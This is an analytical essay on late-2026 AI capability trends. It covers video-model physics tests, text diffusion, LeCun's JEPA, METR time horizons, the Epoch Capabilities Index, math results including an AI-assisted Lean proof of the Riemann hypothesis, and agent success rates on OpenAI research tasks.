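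For balls moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million weights had an average error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This was almost perfect, since the measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside that range, which for a medium-sized model was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

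The models seemed to copy the nearest training example instead of applying a law. A model trained only on fast balls sped up a slow one. When the training videos showed fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls in all 1,400 tests. The models relied most on colour when matching a new case to an old one, followed by size, speed and shape.

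The models were much better at filling gaps and combining familiar things. If the training data left out only a narrow band of speeds, they usually got those speeds right. A more complicated simulation used eight kinds of object, four at a time. When the model had trained on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of new combinations physically wrong. That fell to 10% when it had trained on 60 combinations. The figure was 24% for a smaller model trained on the same 60, so size helped too.

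Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not enable video models to discover physical laws. That is a broad conclusion to draw from models with a few hundred million weights trained only on simple shapes. A model first trained on ordinary video might do better. *PhyCo* (2026) reports that a video model fine-tuned only on simulations of bouncing balls applied what it had learned to a person on a trampoline. When the bounciness was set low, the person landed and did not rebound. But this is one example, and it looks more like combining familiar things than predicting motion outside the training range.

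### What Veo 3 did without special training

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues were much more optimistic in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, then checked whether the resulting video solved a task that Google had not trained the model to do. They tried 62 kinds of task twelve times each and judged the results themselves. They also measured performance more carefully on seven tasks, and generated 18,384 videos in all.

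One of the seven tasks was solving mazes, in which a red circle had to slide along a white path to a green circle without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google released about three months before Veo 3. When asked to take the animals out of a picture and line them up, Veo 3 produced the right number up to 93% of the time within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did no better than chance.

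Allowing ten attempts is generous, because if all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved each one only 14% of the time would still solve 78% of them within ten attempts. Veo 3 also did worse than chance on visual analogies that required it to reflect or rotate an object. On a task about completing symmetrical patterns, the choice of prompt changed the success rate by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues infer that their scores are a lower limit on what Veo 3 can do. That inference is fair, but a robot that relied on such a model would need it to work with ordinary instructions.

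Veo 3 also may not have solved all the puzzles itself. Google's service has an LLM rewrite each prompt before Veo 3 receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the LLM probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone, so Veo 3 probably solved those.

A video can also reach the right ending in an impossible way. In *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025), Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 scored 66% and 70% on reasoning tasks when only the last frame counted, but both fell below 30% when the whole video had to be valid. Wiedemer and colleagues checked the whole path in their maze test, so this finding doesn't undermine their result.

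By early 2026, training on similar puzzles had greatly improved performance. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480. Wan 2.2, whose weights anyone can download, rose from 0.371 to 0.685 after training on a large collection of such puzzles. It still did considerably worse than people, and the gains levelled off as the training data grew.

### Physics tests in 2026

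The best recent test of whether video models obey physical laws is from October 2026. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight models an image and a description of an experiment, and measured what happened in the 1,280 videos they generated. The 40 experiments rely on relationships that hold whatever the scale or speed of the video. For example, a ball thrown at 45° with speed v reaches a height H and lands at a distance R, where

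H = v²/4g and R = v²/g, so H/R = 1/4

The strength of gravity, g, and the speed both cancel, so software can check the ratio by counting pixels.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 did best, with 57.76 out of 100. The worst model scored 18.81. The averages hide enormous differences between experiments:

| Experiment | What should happen | Seedance 2.5 | Range of all eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
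| Connected vessels | The liquid settles at the same level in each | 97 | 93–99 |
| Two pendulums of different mass | They swing in the same time | 80 | 19–80 |
| Light on a mirror | It leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 96 | 0–96 |
| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 30 | 18–35 |
| Collision of equal masses | Total momentum stays the same | 25 | 5–26 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside | The water level falls as the ice melts | 15 | 0–15 |

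A score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of the physics was right, because the scoring gives partial credit for inaccurate measurements and up to 15 points for keeping the objects visible and continuous, however they move. A measurement that fits the law exactly earns full marks, and one that misses by a set tolerance (20% in one pendulum experiment) earns half. Every free-fall video passed the check for visibility and continuity, so the average of 26.6 on free fall implies only about 14 to 17 out of 100 for the physics itself.

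The scoring software seems sound, since correct animations made to test it averaged 97.5. People are less reliable. When asked which of two videos was more physically correct, or whether they were equal, raters agreed with each other only 59% of the time. Small differences between models therefore shouldn't count for much, and viewers who find a video realistic may be poor judges of its physics.

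Gao and colleagues also tested Wan 2.2 before and after the puzzle training described above. The training raised its reasoning score by 85%, but its physics score only rose from 35.7 to 37.8. Its score on reflected light rose from 0 to 96, while its score on the decreasing height of a bouncing ball fell from 86 to 0. If puzzle training had taught the model general physics, the gains would probably have been more even.

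Physics-IQ, an older test, compares generated videos with real recordings of 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the start of a recording and has to continue it for five seconds. A score of 100 means its video matches the first take as closely as the second take does. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found problems in more than half of the samples, including incorrect descriptions. Correcting them and changing the scoring reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs among six models. On the corrected test, models tuned specifically for physics in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) scored between 29 and 44 when they started from an image, and the one that started from a video clip scored 45. One of these models gained about 8 points from a more detailed prompt.

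Video models do much better on some tests. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks for five obvious violations of physics, such as objects that float or pass through each other. In the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), Sora 2 scored 4.84 out of 5 on these checks and Veo 3 scored 4.80. Kling 2.6 scored a perfect 5 but was the worst of the seven listed models at following instructions, which matters because a video in which little happens has few chances to break physical laws. Video models now mostly avoid mistakes that anyone would notice, but they still fail tests that rely on measurement.

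Gao and colleagues did not test Veo, Sora or Google's interactive world model, Genie, so the best closed models may do better than Seedance. Genie also works differently. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), it compresses video frames, infers which action could have led from each frame to the next, and learns to predict the next compressed frame from the current one and the action. A user can then choose actions and explore the result. A planner needs to predict the results of different actions to compare them, but generating a short clip from a fixed starting image doesn't test that ability.

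### Filling in hidden words

To train a text diffusion model, software hides a random share of the words in a passage, perhaps 20% one time and 80% the next, and the network predicts the hidden words from the visible ones on both sides. To write an answer, the model starts with every position hidden, predicts them all, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, and repeats this for the rest. It can therefore produce many words at each step.

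LLaDA, an 8-billion-weight model from early 2025, was broadly competitive with Llama 3 8B, an ordinary LLM of the same size. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion followed in May 2025 and stood out mainly for its speed. They showed that next-word prediction isn't the only way to get a capable language model. There is no public sign that any leading model of 2026 generates text by diffusion, although companies publish little about their designs.

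Text diffusion may matter more if fresh text runs short. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained both kinds of model repeatedly on the same limited text. The ordinary models did better at first but soon began to overfit, fitting the training text more closely while getting worse on text they hadn't seen. With enough computing power, the diffusion models overtook them. A plausible reason is that each repetition hides different words, which gives the diffusion model a new prediction task, while an ordinary model predicts the same words from the same preceding text every time.

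*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that most of diffusion's benefit came from randomly hiding words in the input, and that ordinary models could match or beat diffusion when trained with similar random disruption and a penalty on large weights. So developers can probably get more out of scarce text without switching to diffusion. This makes the text shortage a little less worrying for forecasters, but gives them little reason to expect diffusion to replace next-word prediction.

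### LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels

LeCun agrees that AI has to learn from more than text, but he thinks that generating video is the wrong way to do it. In a video of a car passing a tree, a model can predict the car's path but not the movement of each leaf, and the leaves take up far more pixels. A model that has to generate the whole picture therefore uses much of its capacity on details that are unpredictable and unnecessary for planning. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports that he was still making this argument in a September 2026 conference talk, where he called pixel prediction a false problem.

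His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder, E, turns each part of a video into a list of numbers, and a predictor, P, uses the numbers for the visible part to predict those for the hidden part. Training reduces the error

‖P(E(visible)) − E(hidden)‖²

The encoder can omit the leaves because nothing has to reconstruct them. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same numbers, so training needs an extra rule that forces the numbers to vary between videos.

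The objection to predicting raw pixels is somewhat weaker against modern video generators than it seems. Sora compresses video first, then removes noise from the compressed version. But that version must contain enough information to rebuild the picture, so it can't leave out details such as leaves as freely as JEPA can.

LeCun's approach now has some theory behind it. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a paper he wrote with David Klindt and Randall Balestriero on a version called LeJEPA. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the numbers the model learns correspond to the true hidden state of a scene, such as the positions and speeds of objects. These conditions include that the hidden quantities follow a bell curve and that the training data explores the possibilities evenly. In a simulation of a robot arm with two joints, the model's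 numbers explained about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the data covered the positions evenly. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, they never explained more than 50%.

Real robots mostly produce goal-directed data. Kang and colleagues' video models also did well where the training data covered the possibilities and badly elsewhere, so JEPA has not clearly overcome this limitation. Tech Times reports that a second paper from LeCun's group found current models brittle.

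JEPA's practical results are modest so far. VL-JEPA, a model from December 2025 with 1.6 billion weights, reportedly matched the best 2-billion-weight models at understanding images while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, the match was not a great feat in itself. The article also reports that AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion before it had a product or a research result of its own. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not release a product within months. So the lack of a product is weak evidence against JEPA, but there isn't yet much evidence that it can do what LLMs can't. Gao and colleagues' test can't show whether it can, because JEPA doesn't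 produce videos to measure.

### A part of AGI or a route to it

Nothing in these experiments suggests that a video model could become AGI by itself. The best ones solve small visual puzzles unreliably, and they depend on language models for help with instructions. None of the experiments shows a video model learning to write software or give legal advice. Text diffusion models are more plausibly general, but one that reached AGI would still be a neural network trained on a huge amount of text, and most people would credit language models with the success.

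Video diffusion could still be a useful component, particularly for robots. A robot putting a cup on a shelf could generate videos of several possible actions and choose the one that gets the cup there. For this to work, the model has to predict contact, friction and collisions, which are among the things today's models do worst. Its predictions don't have to be perfect, because a robot that checks its camera ten times a second can correct small errors, but they do have to show correctly which action works better.

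Other components could do the same job. Kang and colleagues made their training videos with an ordinary physics engine, which calculates collisions from equations. An LLM that can write code can use one too, and it can probably work out from a textbook why the water level falls when the ice around a stone melts. But physics engines need a description of every object, which is easy to supply for two balls and hard for a cluttered kitchen. Learned world models, whether they use diffusion or JEPA, could help most with scenes that are hard to describe.

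If models keep failing to predict physical events, that could delay AGI as Metaculus defines it, since its criteria include assembling a model car. But an LLM might meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition even if video models never learn how a ball falls.

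## Benchmark records and past predictions of a plateau

Whether an LLM could do all the desk work in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition depends on which tasks it can finish. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it completes. Time horizons have risen greatly since 2022, although critics said several times in those years that progress was ending.

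### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and times them. In the original study, as emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, people earned extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Models then attempt the same tasks without a time limit, and METR fits a logistic curve to their results:

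P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, so a model that spends ten minutes on a job that takes a person eight hours has completed an eight-hour task.

The measured time horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded METR's first results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the curve passes through both points, GPT-5's horizon was under four minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complained in May 2026 that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliability at all. He is right that the 50% horizon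 doesn't show how long a task a model can complete reliably, but the threshold affects the trend less, since horizons at 80% have grown at a similar rate to those at 50%.

The tasks are a bigger limitation. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original suite combined three sets, ranging from single steps that take a developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts make progress in eight hours. A program could score all of them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: they involve no other agents, seldom limit resources, and rarely penalize mistakes. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to 12 hours of tidy software work, and is weak evidence of how a model would handle a 12-hour day of managing a building site. Witkin also objects that METR timed a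 very small and biased sample of people.

### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' abilities. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could hardly determine the upper limit of its ability.

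METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table combines that figure with Lee's and with METR's May 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

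| Model | Released | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here than in its first test because METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). This change is a reason not to read too much into any single row.

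A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. The table shows a similar rate, with the horizon growing about 13-fold in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling in METR's original study, but the acceleration isn't new. In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, slightly shorter than the November figure.

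The level of the time horizon is much less certain than its trend. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outsider's reanalysis of METR's method, allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, and 40 hours would become 17 or 92.

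At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only a little over four months. An error that grows with the length of the task would matter more. If METR's estimates were accurate for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for week-long ones, part of the recent growth would not be real. ErnestScribbler could not test for a bias in the other direction, which would arise if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. Those people would finish sooner, so METR would record hard tasks as shorter than they are for an ordinary professional.

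### Tasks that need judgment

METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

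In the same account, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That bar is evidently lower than the standard METR's staff apply when they choose an evaluation to use. The zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how often they would adopt an outside researcher's design. If they would adopt one in fifty, zero from a small batch would be unsurprising.

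These results fit uneven progress better than a capability plateau, because the models also improved at the judgment task. How fast they are improving is unclear, because METR has only a few such tasks and two verbal ratings a year apart are too few to establish a trend. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are hard to study and even harder to quantify, and he expects that to continue.

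### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One benchmark can track progress only for a while. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It treats each score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all of these numbers together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that took both their tests.

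The top score on Epoch's index (ECI) rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's trend as 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's version of the index as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Neither trend shows any levelling off. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points means one every 3.7, close to METR's new figure. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence of general ability, because the index and the time horizon both rely on the same sort of checkable task.

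The ECI covers more subjects than METR's suite, and a steady rise shows that models are improving on more than one or two tests. They could still have large gaps, because an average can rise while one ability doesn't improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models had no access to external tools, but only about a year of earlier results was available for comparison.

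A model can also score well without being pleasant to work with. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra equals Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. After trying Astra for longer, he judged in *AI #197* that it was intelligent but had gone backwards on many forms of usefulness, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but no benchmark average would have predicted it.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

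When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, but the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing context.

Astra had to work out each game's rules by playing. Its lower score is the right one for comparing it with earlier models, but the higher one may be more relevant to whether the current approach can solve these games, since that approach includes the software around the model. On either score, a sceptic who treated the March result as a sign that LLMs lacked something had to reconsider within six months.

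A laboratory that knows the test's format can build thousands of similar games for training, even if the exact games are secret. Chollet's objection to high scores therefore applies to his own benchmark. Players also learn quickly whether a move in a short game worked, while it takes longer to learn whether a hiring decision did. ARC Prize has said it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

FrontierMath's hardest set, Tier 4, has research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Faulty problems may have caused some of the early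 failures, but they can't explain most of a rise that large.

A perfect score on Tier 4 shows that a model can solve very hard problems that somebody else has stated precisely. Mathematicians also choose which problems are worth attempting and invent definitions that make other problems easier. A benchmark with fixed answers can't test those skills, though an open problem comes a little closer to testing them.

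### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The most important result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

and extends to complex numbers, is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it ran to 17 million lines.

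Code that passes Lean's checks may not prove the intended theorem. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) explains that the author might have stated the wrong theorem or assumed something equivalent to the answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked for both problems. He found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and proved the version of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Checkers written independently of Lean also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November.

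Formal checkers and outside mathematicians have both confirmed the result. The certified proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not every wider version. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, so the listing is not evidence against the proof.

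Other announcements are at different stages:

| Result | Who announced it | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Several proof checkers and outside mathematicians |
| 722 manuscripts, including one on a case of the Hodge conjecture | OpenAI | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors |
| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI | Best treated as a claim |
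| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic | Best treated as a claim |

OpenAI's October manuscripts came from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Someone still has to check that a Lean proof states the intended theorem, as Sutherland did for Riemann. The VP ≠ VNP result, which Zvi lists among recent breakthroughs, concerns whether some easily defined polynomials take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to calculate. This question is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which the result doesn't settle.

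Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく* (2026) that the summer's mathematical results were less original than they looked. They wrote in September, before the Riemann proof, which is harder to dismiss. The proof is also a good test of Ruthenis's claim that LLMs can't produce new concepts. Alpöge says he steered the work for about six weeks, that Claude suggested important ideas for combining existing methods, and that near the end it "far outpaced" him. Ruthenis could reply that he expected LLMs to combine existing methods.

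A better test was how long experts need to absorb the ideas. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of the argument, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The ideas could be deep, or the proof could just be too long for anyone to read, at 17 million lines. Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, which should help specialists find out. Until they do, the proof is strong evidence that LLMs can solve the hardest open problems, but only weak evidence that they can invent concepts.

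A model's mistakes also do the least harm in mathematics, because a proof checker rejects a bad step before anyone relies on it. Errors therefore don't compound as they do in LeCun's formula. General managers and trial lawyers have no such checker, and results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that skill in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to work that requires judgment.

### The sceptics' record

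In March 2022 Marcus argued in a Nautilus essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns from scale and that larger models were not becoming reliable or truthful enough. He argued that progress would require combining neural networks with symbols. GPT-4 appeared a year later. Since GPT-3.5, METR's time horizon has grown nearly 5,000-fold.

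Marcus said in May 2026 that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and he credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters. He is partly right, since OpenAI's gains up to GPT-5.2 came mainly after pretraining, and agents rely heavily on tools. But reinforcement learning trains the same deep networks, so deep learning as a whole had not hit a wall, and pretraining sped up again in 2026. His warning about reliability has proved much more accurate than the claim in his title.

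The reports of late 2024 were narrower. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and it disappointed many people. Anyone who had predicted only that a larger GPT-4 would disappoint would have been right, but it was a mistake to infer that AI progress was ending. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that during 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25%, and on FrontierMath from about 10% to 25%, largely without bigger training runs.

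GPT-5 caused a similar reaction in August 2025. METR first estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, only a quarter longer than that of Grok 4, the previous best. But the horizon of OpenAI's o3 had been 1 hour 32 minutes in April, so the horizons of OpenAI's models were still doubling roughly every seven months, the rate METR had originally measured. People were disappointed because they had expected faster progress than the trend. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had about four times GPT-5's horizon.

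Forecasters who expected slower but continued progress also predicted too little. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee in early 2026, said that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but the horizon had reached about 40 hours by November. The writer already considered their month-old forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing power. About ten months later, the horizon was still growing tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown would have to come in 2027.

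### Optimistic predictions that failed

Marcus did better when he attacked a specific optimistic forecast. After METR's first graph appeared in 2025, some people on social media predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks longer than an hour. Marcus rejected the claim as absurd in *The latest AI scaling graph*, a post that drew on work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In March 2026, when the 12 months were nearly over, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). They would have done better on tasks of just over an hour, but they could not do most of the messiest work. The same forecast would have been too cautious for METR's tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours.

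*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, made more precise predictions. It predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by the end of August 2025. Commenters on tdo's post put the best model at about 75%. One commenter also pointed out that the scenario's curve had the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's 25 minutes so soon.

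That commenter was right about 2025 but would have been wrong to dismiss the scenario. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about four hours at 80% success in early 2026, only a few months later than the scenario's curve predicted. Actual progress has since fallen further behind the scenario. Naam notes that by late 2026 the scenario had AI completing software tasks that take people months, while METR's longest horizon is about a week. He finds a gap of more than a hundredfold on real work inside companies. The miss is more forgivable because the scenario's writers had warned that benchmark times might translate badly into real ones, though many readers ignored the warning.

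The *AI 2027* scenario has fared better on how much AI speeds up AI research. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says this is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline and notes that the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If the estimate is right, AI agents have already sped up research as much as *AI 2027* expected from far more capable agents, even though they still fail at month-long projects.

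## Performance in real research and paid work

Paid work is messier than METR's tasks. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are connected to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published their agents' success rates on tasks from their own staff, which were far below what the benchmarks suggest.

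### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates are estimates. For its first report, in September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify tasks as successes or failures, and sorted them by how long a person would probably need. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish. Agents are probably better at tasks with a clear outcome, so the success rate across all the work may well be lower. The classifier could also mistake plausible work for correct work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of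 work to fix.

OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with those from September. In that earlier report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so agents got a good deal more done with a person steering them than they could have alone.

OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes. The effect could be large, because success varies so much with the kind of work. These are the rates for August to mid-October, and some of the categories are broader than others:

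| Kind of work | Success without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

If researchers gave agents one monitoring task for every three tasks of writing code to serve models, the agents would succeed 38.5% of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would succeed 52% of the time without having improved. But a shift in the tasks researchers delegate could also have hidden progress. In September OpenAI said that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which are presumably harder. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and only a very large change in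 the choice of tasks could produce that on its own.

Code for serving models has the lowest success rate in the table, even though developers can test it, while communication is near the top. This doesn't fit the simplest version of uneven progress, in which models do best wherever a computer can check the answer. One possible reason is that these rates mix tasks of all lengths, and answering a question usually takes less time than rewriting part of a serving system. Another is that the code has to fit a large private system that wasn't in any model's pretraining data.

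Researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes a survey of 101 research staff in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its failures do little harm and someone notices them.

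The report also has some evidence on whether LLMs can come up with new ideas, an ability Ruthenis thinks they lack. Researchers credited all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the report, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. These are a few recollections, and a useful suggestion may fall well short of a new concept, but they show a change within a few months. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

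### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses the company data to argue that benchmark charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. For comparison, he estimates METR's 80% time horizon from each model's ECI score. These estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the figures he calculated from the company data.

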